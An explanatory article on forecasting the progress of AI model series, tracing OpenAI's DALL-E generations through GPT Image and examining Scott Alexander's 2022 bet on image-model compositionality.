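# Projecting an AI model series several years ahead from its past generations

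## What it means to project a model series from one leap

DALL-E is a series of OpenAI programs that generate images from written descriptions. OpenAI announced the first on 5 January 2021 and the second, DALL-E 2, on 6 April 2022. The images improved so much in those fifteen months that some observers expected DALL-E 3 and DALL-E 4 to bring equally large improvements. People make the same forecast about other AI systems, especially GPT, OpenAI's numbered series of language models.

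A model series here means the models that one developer releases under one name with successive numbers, such as DALL-E or GPT. Each numbered member is a generation, so DALL-E 2 is the second generation of its series. A leap is the improvement from one generation to the next, whether measured or only observed. Naive extrapolation means assuming that the last leap will repeat, without modelling what caused it.

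### What a user could get from DALL-E 1 and DALL-E 2

The first DALL-E made small pictures, 256 pixels on a side. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the post that introduced it, showed 32 pictures for each caption in its interactive displays. OpenAI had generated 512 per caption and picked the best 32 using CLIP, a second model that rates how well a picture fits a text. Willison (2021), in *5th January 2021*, a same-day note on his blog, called the examples "astonishing" and singled out a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog. But fifteen months later, Kahn (2022) wrote in *Move over, Photoshop* that the original could draw only in a cartoonish manner, often against a plain background.

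DALL-E 2 made pictures 1,024 pixels on a side. Kahn described photo-quality images with complex backgrounds and realistic shadows and reflections, and an editing tool that let a user draw a box around a dog's beret and ask for a red one. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, a newsletter piece from June 2022, reported that a typed request returned ten pictures in about fifteen seconds, and said the second version "feels like a radical leap forward". OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* reports that when the company asked evaluators to compare it with the first DALL-E, they preferred the newer model for matching the caption 71.7% of the time and for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

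Few people could run that comparison themselves. OpenAI first opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of testers and widened access over the following months, so much of the public first saw it through pictures that testers had chosen to post. The leap people saw was therefore between two sets of pictures, each selected by hand or by machine, and it might have looked larger or smaller with random samples from both models.

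It was also uneven. Both versions had trouble with compositionality, or putting each object, attribute and relation where the prompt (the typed request) says it belongs. OpenAI tested the first DALL-E with a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants, where the model has to match each colour to its garment, and admitted that the success rate fell sharply as captions gained objects. Kahn noted that DALL-E 2, asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, sometimes put the red one underneath. Swimmer963, an early tester, found in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022) that it blended Captain America with Iron Man when a prompt asked for both. The writer Scott Alexander made a public bet in 2022 on how soon image models would overcome problems with compositionality. The series had also become worse at spelling. The writer Gwern, replying to Swimmer963, recalled that the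 first DALL-E had put imperfect but recognizable words on teapots and storefronts, and judged DALL-E 2 far worse at it.

Still, people had understandable reasons for using DALL-E as a gauge. Anyone can compare two pictures side by side, which is harder to do with two language models. The versions shared a name and a maker, which suggests a single thing improving, and they came out a short time apart. Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times in August 2022 that the system was "improving quickly", citing images four times as detailed as those of the year before. As late as October 2023, Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* advised readers who wanted to know how fast AI was improving to try an image generator instead of ChatGPT.

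### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from DALL-E 1 and DALL-E 2 to some later version goes like this:

1. DALL-E 2 is better than DALL-E 1 by a certain amount.
2. Each later version will be better than the one before it by the same amount.
3. Later versions will arrive at the same interval, about fifteen months.
4. So by a given year the series will be able to do some particular thing, X.

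Every line needs an assumption of its own, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

To project that a model series will improve by a certain amount, a forecaster needs a scale. Even for resolution, the amount depends on the unit. DALL-E 2's pictures have four times as many pixels along each side as DALL-E's, and sixteen times as many in total. A preference rate of 88.8% shows how often evaluators chose the newer picture, but not how much better they thought it was. The usual remedy is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. MATH, for example, is a collection of competition mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. But a model series that climbs from 40% to 80% in one generation has no room to gain another 40 points, and once every leading model scores 98% or so, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them.

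"The same amount" can mean the same addition or the same multiplication. Both fit a single leap perfectly, but over several generations the choice between them affects the projection more than anything else. At fifteen months per generation, the five years after April 2022 would bring four more generations, ending with a DALL-E 6 in April 2027. If each generation adds 768 pixels per side, as DALL-E 2 did, DALL-E 6 makes pictures 4,096 pixels wide. If each multiplies the width by four, as DALL-E 2 also did, the pictures are 262,144 pixels wide and contain about 69 billion pixels each, which is more than almost anyone would want.

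Whether the leap repeats depends on what produced it. One possible cause is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of course notes by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, gives about 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, and 1.35 × 10²⁴ for the previous record holder. Forecasters usually measure such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. PaLM's lead over the previous record holder was a little more than a quarter of an order of magnitude.

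Compute matters to a forecaster because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's training error from its size, data and compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. If a developer's last leap came from moving along such a curve, there is some reason to expect the next tenfold increase to help too, provided that the developer can pay for it. A leap that came from a new method gives no such reason. In either case, the formula predicts only training error, and the forecaster still has to work out how a lower error would change what the model can do.

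The interval between releases is a separate assumption about a company's schedule. Fifteen months after DALL-E 2 would have been July 2023. DALL-E 3 reached ChatGPT's paying subscribers that October, about three months later than projected. That error is fairly small, but repeated in every generation it would add up to a year by DALL-E 6. The uneven pace of improvement is a bigger problem for the method. According to Platformer, DALL-E's quality did not improve over those eighteen months, while the rival generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion got much better. Somebody watching only the DALL-E series would have seen a long pause and then a jump, even though the field was improving throughout.

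*Synthetic Media and The Future of Film*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the whole inference explicitly. It assumes that the current rate of progress continues, and concludes that generated images will be indistinguishable from photographs within "a handful of years". It then assumes that video will improve as fast as still images had, which gives near-photorealistic clips within several years, or within the decade if video takes twice as long. It also asks why anyone would pay an illustrator $500 when "DALL·E 4" could do the job as well for free. The video forecast depends heavily on applying a rate observed for still images to a different task. The rate was not very stable either. The post had predicted that a large video model would surprise the general public in several years. Fifteen days later, after three new research results, its author thought this could happen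 by the end of 2022.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes zeroth-order from first-order forecasts. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's best system and adds whatever improvements seem reasonable. In April 2022, that might have meant predicting a DALL-E 3 much like DALL-E 2, with fewer smudged edges. A first-order forecast assumes that improvement will continue at its measured past rate.

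The terms come from mathematical approximation. If f(t) is the quantity of interest and t₀ is today, the zeroth-order approximation is f(t) ≈ f(t₀), and the first-order one is f(t) ≈ f(t₀) + r(t − t₀), where r is the recent rate of change. For something that grows by a steady percentage, the forecaster applies the second formula to the logarithm of f. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* uses this stricter meaning, in which a zeroth-order forecast assumes that today will look like yesterday. That assumption is often fine. If the last three homework assignments took 12 to 16 hours each, the next one probably will too.

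Steinhardt prefers first-order forecasts for machine learning because judgments of what "feels reasonable" are open to bias and tend to be too low in a fast-moving field. His course notes use the start of the Covid pandemic as an example. In February 2020 most people expected the end of March to look like the middle of February, while a line through the logarithm of recent case counts would have warned them otherwise. A line through the number of free intensive-care beds would not have, so the choice of what to extrapolate matters a great deal. Similarly, extrapolating spelling from the first two generations of DALL-E would have led to a forecast that DALL-E 3 would spell even worse. But Google announced a rival model, Imagen, in May 2022, and its sample pictures contained good text.

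Well-measured trends can also change pace. The same notes put growth in the computing behind the largest AI experiments at about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, but a footnote added when PaLM took the record revises the recent rate to about twofold a year. Steinhardt recommends measuring a rate over some stretch of history, then looking for reasons it might slow down or speed up. Naive extrapolation from DALL-E 2 is a first-order forecast that takes neither precaution, since it takes its rate from a single interval and makes no adjustment.

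### The case for and against

The best argument for projecting the leap is that the usual alternative, assuming that an AI system's faults will last, has often proved wrong, and quickly. Imagen appeared within weeks of the first complaints about DALL-E 2's spelling and muddled colours, and *Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* already counted several of those faults as solved. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, writes that the mathematical ability of Google's Minerva model surprised him and many competitive forecasters. In his blog post *DALL•E 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, recalled that a decade earlier the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical labour first and cognitive labour later. He concluded that predictions about AI are very difficult, which doesn't favour trend lines either. But a forecaster who projects a trend at least commits to a rate that other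 people can check, and *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* adds that most people underestimate how long trends last.

However, a version number doesn't measure a fixed amount of progress. A developer decides when a model deserves a new number, and the work behind one number may have little in common with the work behind the next. Aditya Ramesh, one of DALL-E's creators, told the technology site TNW that the team had concentrated on image resolution and speed "rather than building a bigger system", so growth in size alone can't justify expecting DALL-E 3 to repeat the leap. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists two research advances between DALL-E 1 and DALL-E 2, one of them an image model called GLIDE. Neither has a DALL-E number, so a forecaster who counts by name sees one step where OpenAI's researchers took several. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can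 currently do is not the story*, argues more broadly that forecasters should ask how hard a task fundamentally is, as well as how fast past capabilities have grown. Two generations also provide only two data points, which a straight line, an accelerating curve and a curve about to flatten would all fit.

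## Finding the cause of the leap in OpenAI's image models

A developer can improve on its last model by scaling up the same method, using more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more data or more training compute. It can also change the method, by designing the system differently or training it on a different kind of data. Scaling laws help forecast only the first kind of improvement. A new method may give one large gain and then little more, and nobody can predict when the next new method will appear.

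Most leaps mix the two. A forecaster can separate them by comparing the size, data and design of both generations in their technical papers, then looking for an ablation. This is an experiment in which researchers change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. OpenAI published a paper on each of the three DALL-E models, so the series is good practice.

### DALL-E 1: a picture as a sequence of tokens

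Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, built the first DALL-E much like a language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Pictures don't come in tokens, and using raw pixel values instead would make the sequence very long, since a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, three per pixel. Much of the model's capacity would also go into fine texture instead of the shapes that make an object recognizable.

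The team therefore worked in two stages. First they trained a compressor, called a discrete variational autoencoder, that turns a picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens and back into pixels. The grid has 1,024 tokens, 192 times fewer than the numbers in the original picture, and each token takes one of 8,192 values. Then they placed up to 256 caption tokens in front of the image tokens and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, to predict the combined sequence.

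To make a new picture, the transformer starts from the caption y and predicts the first image token t₁, then the second given the caption and the first, and so on to the end of the grid:

p(t₁, …, t₁₀₂₄ | y) = p(t₁ | y) × p(t₂ | y, t₁) × … × p(t₁₀₂₄ | y, t₁, …, t₁₀₂₃)

The compressor's second half then converts the finished grid into pixels. Models that generate each piece based on the earlier pieces are called autoregressive.

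The transformer had 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. Preliminary experiments had used at most 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3 million pictures, so the final model was ten times larger and used about 76 times as much data. When five people voted on each comparison, the majority found its output more realistic than that of an earlier system, DF-GAN, 90% of the time. DALL-E's results were helped by CLIP, which selected the best of 512 pictures. The paper credits scale for the improvement and suggests that further scaling may bring more progress.

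The compression reduced picture quality, which OpenAI measured with FID, a score for how much a collection of generated pictures differs statistically from a collection of real ones. Lower scores are better. On ordinary pictures, DALL-E came within 2 points of the best earlier system. When both the real and the generated pictures were slightly blurred, DALL-E led by about 6 points. So its pictures had roughly the right content but lacked fine detail, which fits the cartoonish look that Kahn described.

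Someone who read this paper in 2021 would reasonably have guessed that DALL-E 2 would be a bigger transformer with a finer grid.

### DALL-E 2: fewer parameters and a different design

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system OpenAI built instead, which relies on CLIP and doesn't predict image tokens. CLIP converts a picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, and converts a caption into another such list, so that a picture and a caption that belong together get similar numbers.

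DALL-E 2 runs this process backwards. A component called the prior takes the caption and produces a CLIP embedding that a matching picture might have. A second component, the decoder, turns the embedding into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. The decoder is a diffusion model: during training it learns to remove noise from pictures, and to generate one it starts from pure noise and cleans it up, here over 250 steps. Two further diffusion models enlarge the result to 256 and then 1,024 pixels on a side. With x for the picture, y for the caption and z for the embedding, the design is

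P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

where the prior supplies the second factor and the decoder the first.

The prior has 1 billion parameters, the decoder 3.5 billion, and the two enlargers 0.7 and 0.3 billion. Excluding CLIP, that adds up to 5.5 billion, less than half of DALL-E 1's 12 billion. The research version of these components was also trained on the same roughly 250 million pictures as DALL-E 1, although CLIP was trained on about 650 million. The version OpenAI released to users was of similar size but was trained for longer on a larger dataset, which the company filtered for aesthetic quality and safety.

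These counts rule out a larger transformer as the cause of the leap, and they are consistent with what Ramesh told TNW about not building a bigger system. They don't prove that OpenAI used less compute to train DALL-E 2, because a small model can train for a long time. The research version of DALL-E 2 scored an FID of 10.39 on a standard set of captioned photographs, against about 28 for DALL-E 1.

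GLIDE, an unnumbered OpenAI model that came between DALL-E 1 and DALL-E 2, helps narrow down the cause. It was already a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, and DALL-E 2's decoder has the same architecture, but GLIDE worked directly from the caption, without a CLIP embedding. GLIDE's FID was 12.24, about nine-tenths of the way from DALL-E 1's score to DALL-E 2's.

Human raters gave a similar answer. When Ramesh and colleagues asked them to compare DALL-E 2's design directly with GLIDE, they chose the newer design 48.9% of the time for realism, a tie within the margin of error, and 45.3% of the time for matching the caption, a small loss. They clearly preferred it only for variety, at 70.5%. So when OpenAI's evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 over DALL-E 1 for both realism and caption matching, they were probably responding mostly to diffusion. This inference is uncertain because that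 comparison didn't include GLIDE and because, as the paper notes, FID doesn't always agree with human judgment.

Diffusion models also benefit from guidance, which strengthens the caption's influence at each cleaning step. Turning guidance up makes pictures more realistic but less varied. As guidance rose, GLIDE's different attempts at the same caption converged on the same camera angle and colours, while the CLIP embedding kept DALL-E 2's pictures from converging in this way. It's hard to see how a developer could make this improvement a second time, so to a forecaster the leap of April 2022 looks mostly like a change of method.

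### What the new design made worse

The CLIP embedding also had drawbacks. DALL-E 2 had more trouble than GLIDE in giving each cube its own colour when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the embedding records which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. To check, they converted existing pictures into embeddings and had the decoder rebuild them. Even with no caption to misunderstand, the decoder swapped colours between objects. DALL-E 2 also had trouble with spelling, perhaps because the embedding doesn't store the exact letters in a picture. The system also received its captions as chunks of words rather than individual letters, which hid the spelling from it.

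Gwern built a wider argument on this in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, his reply to the question of how many of DALL-E 2's failures more compute and data would fix. An embedding has a fixed size, so it loses some of the details when a caption describes a crowded scene. CLIP is also trained to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, and the pictures it compares rarely contain the same objects in different arrangements, so training does little to teach it the difference between a red box on a blue one and a blue box on a red one. DALL-E 1's pictures were blurry, but it built them token by token from the full caption. Gwern concluded that the CLIP design had damaged compositionality and spelling while the pictures became more realistic.

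Gwern had less evidence for compositionality than for spelling. As he pointed out, the paper compares GLIDE and DALL-E 2 on only one pair of cube prompts. DALL-E 1 wasn't reliable either. When asked for a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or showed the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. On spelling, Gwern could point to much smaller models that already wrote legible text, which suggests that DALL-E 2's design or data caused the problem, not image generation as such. He acknowledged that OpenAI's licensed training pictures might have contained too little text.

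Gwern also predicted that known techniques would fix all of these problems, above all a proper language model to process the caption, plus more scale. Within months, Google's Imagen provided evidence for this. Imagen was a diffusion model like DALL-E 2, and its samples contained readable words. In the DALL-E 3 paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues credit Imagen with improving how well image models follow prompts by using a language model already trained on text.

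Google's other model of 2022, Parti, used the same approach as DALL-E 1. According to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a survey of AI-generated art, a transformer in Parti predicts image tokens from the caption and a separate component turns them into a picture. Parti's FID was 7.23, better than DALL-E 2's 10.39, and Betker and colleagues cite Parti as showing that scaling up autoregressive models also improves how well they follow prompts. Other groups had kept working on this approach. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a model by Ding and colleagues that combined a similar compressor with a GPT-style transformer of 4 billion parameters.

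So OpenAI had dropped the token method before the method reached its limit. A forecaster who sees a developer switch methods can't conclude that the old one had no room left to improve. For Parti, Google had also replaced DALL-E 1's compressor and added a separate text encoder (the component that converts a caption into numbers), so Parti's success doesn't show how far DALL-E 1 would have got just by being made larger.

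### DALL-E 3: the same pictures with better captions

For the third generation, OpenAI changed the training data. Captions on the internet are often short, wrong or really advertisements. They seldom mention the position, number or colour of objects, or the text on signs, so a model trained on them gets little practice in matching such details. Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model to supply them. They first taught it to describe a picture's main subject in a few words, then taught a second version to write long descriptions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. They ran both over the whole training set.

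The team then ran an ablation to isolate the effect of the captions. It trained three diffusion models of the same design on the same images for 500,000 steps each. One used the original captions, one used short synthetic captions 95% of the time, and one used long synthetic captions 95% of the time. The team used CLIP to estimate how well each model's images matched their captions. The two models trained on synthetic captions scored much higher than the baseline on long synthetic captions, but this test favoured them because they had trained on captions in that style. They still did slightly better on the original human captions. Better captions therefore helped on their own, though the benefit was smaller on the fairer test.

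DALL-E 3 itself used 95% synthetic captions. The paper compares it with the version of DALL-E 2 in use in September 2023 on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts that Google introduced with Imagen. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, against 49.0% of DALL-E 2's. On another test, DALL-E 3 scored 81.1% for giving objects the right colours, and DALL-E 2 scored 59.2%. GPT-4 was no better than chance at some tasks, such as counting objects, so the team also asked people to judge. Their votes put DALL-E 3 ahead by 141 points on the Elo rating scale, which by the usual formula means winning about 69% of comparisons.

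In a footnote to the paper, the team cautions against crediting the captions with all of this, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they couldn't test separately. It was a scaled-up version of the models in the ablation. It used T5, a language model, to encode the prompt, as Gwern had recommended in general terms. It also did its diffusion in a compressed space, using an autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues, a group outside OpenAI, had trained.

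OpenAI also used GPT-4 to expand users' prompts, because a model trained on long captions works best with long prompts and users mostly type short ones. The expanded prompts raised DALL-E 3's DrawBench score by 10.6 points to 81.0%, and DALL-E 2's by 3.4 points. A forecaster in 2022 who studied only image models would have had no reason to include this use of a language model in a projection.

In the team's tests, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave better results, but DALL-E 3 was already trained on 95%, which leaves little room to raise the share further. The remaining way to improve the captions is to improve the captioning model, and the team expected gains there to carry over to the image model. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stood, so DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases like "to the left of". Words in its pictures also still had missing or extra letters,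 which the team tentatively attributed to the T5 text encoder handling whole words as single tokens.

### GPT-4o and the end of the DALL-E name

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator built into GPT-4o, its general model for text, sound and pictures. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it had long believed image generation should be a primary capability of its language models. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the new generator replaced DALL-E 3 as the default in ChatGPT.

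GPT-4o's image generator returned to the idea behind DALL-E 1. In *Truly multimodal*, the blogger tulip4attoo quotes OpenAI documentation that contrasts DALL-E, "a diffusion model", with the autoregressive generator in GPT-4o. That description of DALL-E fits the second and third versions but not the first. In the Chinese edition of the launch post, OpenAI adds that it trained the model jointly on online images and text, then gave it intensive further training. DALL-E 1 had also modelled captions and pictures as one stream. Unlike DALL-E 1, GPT-4o is a general model, so it can draw on general knowledge and the conversation so far, and a user can correct a picture by asking for changes.

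The details of GPT-4o's image generation are much less certain than those of the DALL-E models. A sample picture in the launch post shows a whiteboard with a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", but OpenAI presented the picture as a demonstration of handwriting, not as a specification. The newsletter Interconnects reported a best guess that GPT-4o produces a first version in patches from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then finishes it. If that's right, OpenAI combined autoregression and diffusion.

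The results improved in the areas where DALL-E 2 had been weakest. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI brings advanced image generation to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Sora* reports OpenAI's claim that the model could handle prompts with 10 to 20 different objects. OpenAI also advertised accurate text, but that problem may not have been fully solved. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) still described clean text as a "newfound ability" when Google's Nano Banana Pro managed it that November. By mid-2026, Gwern had added to his old essay that several generators wrote large amounts of accurate text and that people had mostly forgotten the problem. His 2022 forecast had come true, though he had given no date and had allowed that OpenAI might leave an obvious fix undone for a long time.

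OpenAI then withdrew the DALL-E models without ever releasing a DALL-E 4. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model retirements, records that the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and on 12 May 2026 removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API, the service through which other software uses its models. The technology site Notebookcheck later reported that DALL-E was also about to disappear from ChatGPT.

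The successors are named GPT Image. OpenAI offered GPT-4o's image technology to developers as gpt-image-1 in April 2025 and followed it with gpt-image-1.5 that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. In April 2026 it released gpt-image-2, which added a reasoning step before drawing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that within 12 hours the model led the Image Arena leaderboard by 242 points, the largest lead recorded there.

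Version 2.5 followed in September and version 2.6 by early November. In its retirement list in mid-November 2026, OpenAI recommended two variants of version 2.6, gpt-image-2.6-sunburst and gpt-image-2.6-flare, as replacements for every older image model listed. These older models included gpt-image-2, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 10 February 2027. GPT Image 2.6 is therefore OpenAI's current image model as of December 2026. The image-software company Artlist describes Flare as the variant for everyday speed and Sunburst as the one for precise work.

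| Generation | Date | Method | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 1 | January 2021 | A transformer predicts a grid of image tokens | Range of subjects, without training for a particular test |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | A prior predicts a CLIP embedding, and diffusion models turn it into a picture | Realism, resolution and variety; spelling got worse |
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | Diffusion in a compressed space, with a T5 text encoder and 95% synthetic captions | Following the prompt, including colours and textures |
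| GPT-4o image generation (gpt-image-1) | March 2025 | Autoregressive generation inside a general model | Text, prompts with many objects, editing by conversation |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | Apparently autoregressive, with a reasoning step first | Long and accurate text; a record lead on Image Arena |
| GPT Image 2.5 | September 2026 | Update within the GPT Image 2 family | Detail, reliable editing, up to 50% less waiting than for 2.0 |
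| GPT Image 2.6 | By November 2026 | Update within the GPT Image 2 family | Vector graphics and short animated loops |

From DALL-E 1 to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the method with every generation rather than just scaling up the previous one. Image generation kept improving, so a forecaster in April 2022 would have been right to expect much better pictures from somebody within a few years, but would have had the wrong method if they expected a larger DALL-E 2, or the wrong name if they expected a DALL-E 6 in 2027. Several of the useful ideas came from outside OpenAI, which is a reason to expect progress to outlast any one design. But that depends on researchers continuing to find new methods, and forecasters can't tell how often they will from the scaling curve of an old method.

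## Stating a forecast that can be judged, as in the 2022 image bet

Whether a 2022 forecast about DALL-E was right depends a great deal on its wording. Forecasting that image generators would get much better was safe but gave people little to plan around. It was riskier to forecast that DALL-E 3 would fix DALL-E 2's mistakes, but people could have argued for years about what counted as fixing them. Scott Alexander made the riskier kind of forecast in June 2022, and a commenter on his blog got him to turn it into a bet with written terms. People still argued about it for three years, but they had specific terms to argue about, and both sides eventually agreed on who had won.

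### From an argument to five prompts

The argument began with a post about stained glass, in which Alexander described DALL-E 2's trouble with compositionality. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of it after "a few months of future research". The commenter, Vitor, thought the problem went much deeper. Alexander recounted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that Vitor believed such systems lacked an internal model of the world. Vitor called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human abilities.

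Vitor also called one of Alexander's older projections naive. By Vitor's account, Alexander had expected in June 2020 that by about 2022 there would be GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters, roughly 570 times GPT-3's 175 billion. This is a fair reason to doubt Alexander's ability to predict model size, but it doesn't show whether he could predict what image models would be able to draw, which was the question in dispute.

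Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to word it. Alexander proposed five scenes, each in a set style:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick.
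5. As pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model of the time and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. He could choose which model was best, and either man could ask somebody else with access to run the test. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would settle any disagreement.

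These terms replaced every loose part of Alexander's guess. They also made it much easier to satisfy, since a few months became three years and most of the problems became three scenes. Ten attempts per prompt helped him too. If a model gets a scene right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it passes that prompt with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that draws the scene correctly 6.7% of the time therefore has an even chance of passing, and one that succeeds 20% of the time passes 89% of the time. Alexander could have won with three good pictures out of fifty. Vitor had denied that anyone would truly solve the problem soon, but he agreed to a test that a model could pass without coming close to solving it.

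Neither man stated a probability. Each staked $100, which shows only that he thought his own side more likely than not, so Alexander may have been 55% or 95% sure.

### Three years of scores

| Images from | Model | Score | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 3/5, cut to 1/5 | Alexander, then Surge AI's raters |
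| September 2022 | Parti (Google) | 2/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | 0/5 | Alexander |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2/5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0/5 | Surge AI's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | about 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5/5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Imagen's score fell from 3/5 to 1/5 although the pictures stayed the same. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the farmer as correct. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt" at a farmer because he thought the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. In the same post, he gave DALL-E 2 no credit for a farmer who stood in front of a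 cathedral instead of inside it. Both decisions are defensible, but together they favoured the model that would win him the bet.

Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some took the object on its rump for a globe or thought the robot was holding it. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

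Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or put the bell on the llama's tail. This check is useful because a judge who has read the prompt knows what to look for and may see it too easily.

Surge's raters didn't find Imagen clearly better than DALL-E 2 either. Twenty of them compared the two models without knowing which was which, and they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. One of DALL-E 2's wins was the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the full three years.

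The limit on attempts came even closer to affecting the result for Parti, Google's other model, which passed two prompts within the ten images allowed and got a third right in the eleventh.

In January 2024 Surge AI reran the prompts with five raters. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It failed the other three prompts every time, though two images of the fox came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt took the red thing at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry. Under the rule, the cat and the farmer each count as one pass, despite their different success rates. With a single attempt per prompt, DALL-E 3 would have got about one scene right on average.

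In December 2024, a set of Imagen 3 pictures finally showed the llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander gave the set 3/5 because the raven picture wasn't really stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. Another person who tried Imagen 3 that month generated only four images per prompt and gave it 4/5, accepting the fox. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander couldn't reach Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its end date.

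On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, so its result didn't depend on the generous number of attempts allowed. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander wrote that the judges now seemed right to have rejected the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence. OpenAI had released this image generator about two months before the deadline. If the bet had lasted two years instead of three, Vitor would probably have won, since the best score Surge had given by then was 2/5.

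Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had handled the bet. In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander apologized and admitted that he had slightly changed the terms to suit what the models could do, then claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting Vitor. His victory post had said that both men agreed to the switch to robots. Substitutions like this are hard to foresee, but the terms could at least have required both men to approve them.

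### What forecasters expected by the end of 2023

Metaculus' public question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on 22 December 2022 and depended on whether Chen was satisfied. The community forecast, from 85 forecasters, is 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%. Alexander cites a lower figure of 62% from prediction markets. After Surge's second test, the answer was no.

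One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The outcome here was no, so 90% scores 0.81 and 62% scores 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. One question can't show that either group was generally overconfident, but the mistake was a common one. Image models were improving quickly, and forecasters expected them to reach a particular threshold well before they did. DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short, and the undisputed win came seventeen months after the end of 2023.

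Forecasters also had to predict how the judge would rule. Chen's raters had already rejected two of the three scenes that Alexander counted for Imagen, so forecasters had some warning that a picture that looked right at a glance might not pass. Alexander reports that the ruling still outraged people on the prediction markets.

Even Alexander, who had proposed the terms, misremembered them. When he reported Chen's verdict in *Open Thread 311* in early 2024, he wrote that he had made the bet the previous year, with a deadline "before 2025". He had made it in June 2022, with a deadline of June 2025.

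### The looser projection in the same post

In *My Bet*, the June 2022 post explaining why he had accepted the bet, Alexander also made a broader projection, based on a pattern he saw in arguments over AI. A company releases an impressive model, a critic shows that it fails at something simple, and a year or two later a bigger model handles the same task easily. The critic he mainly had in mind was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that such models lack real understanding.

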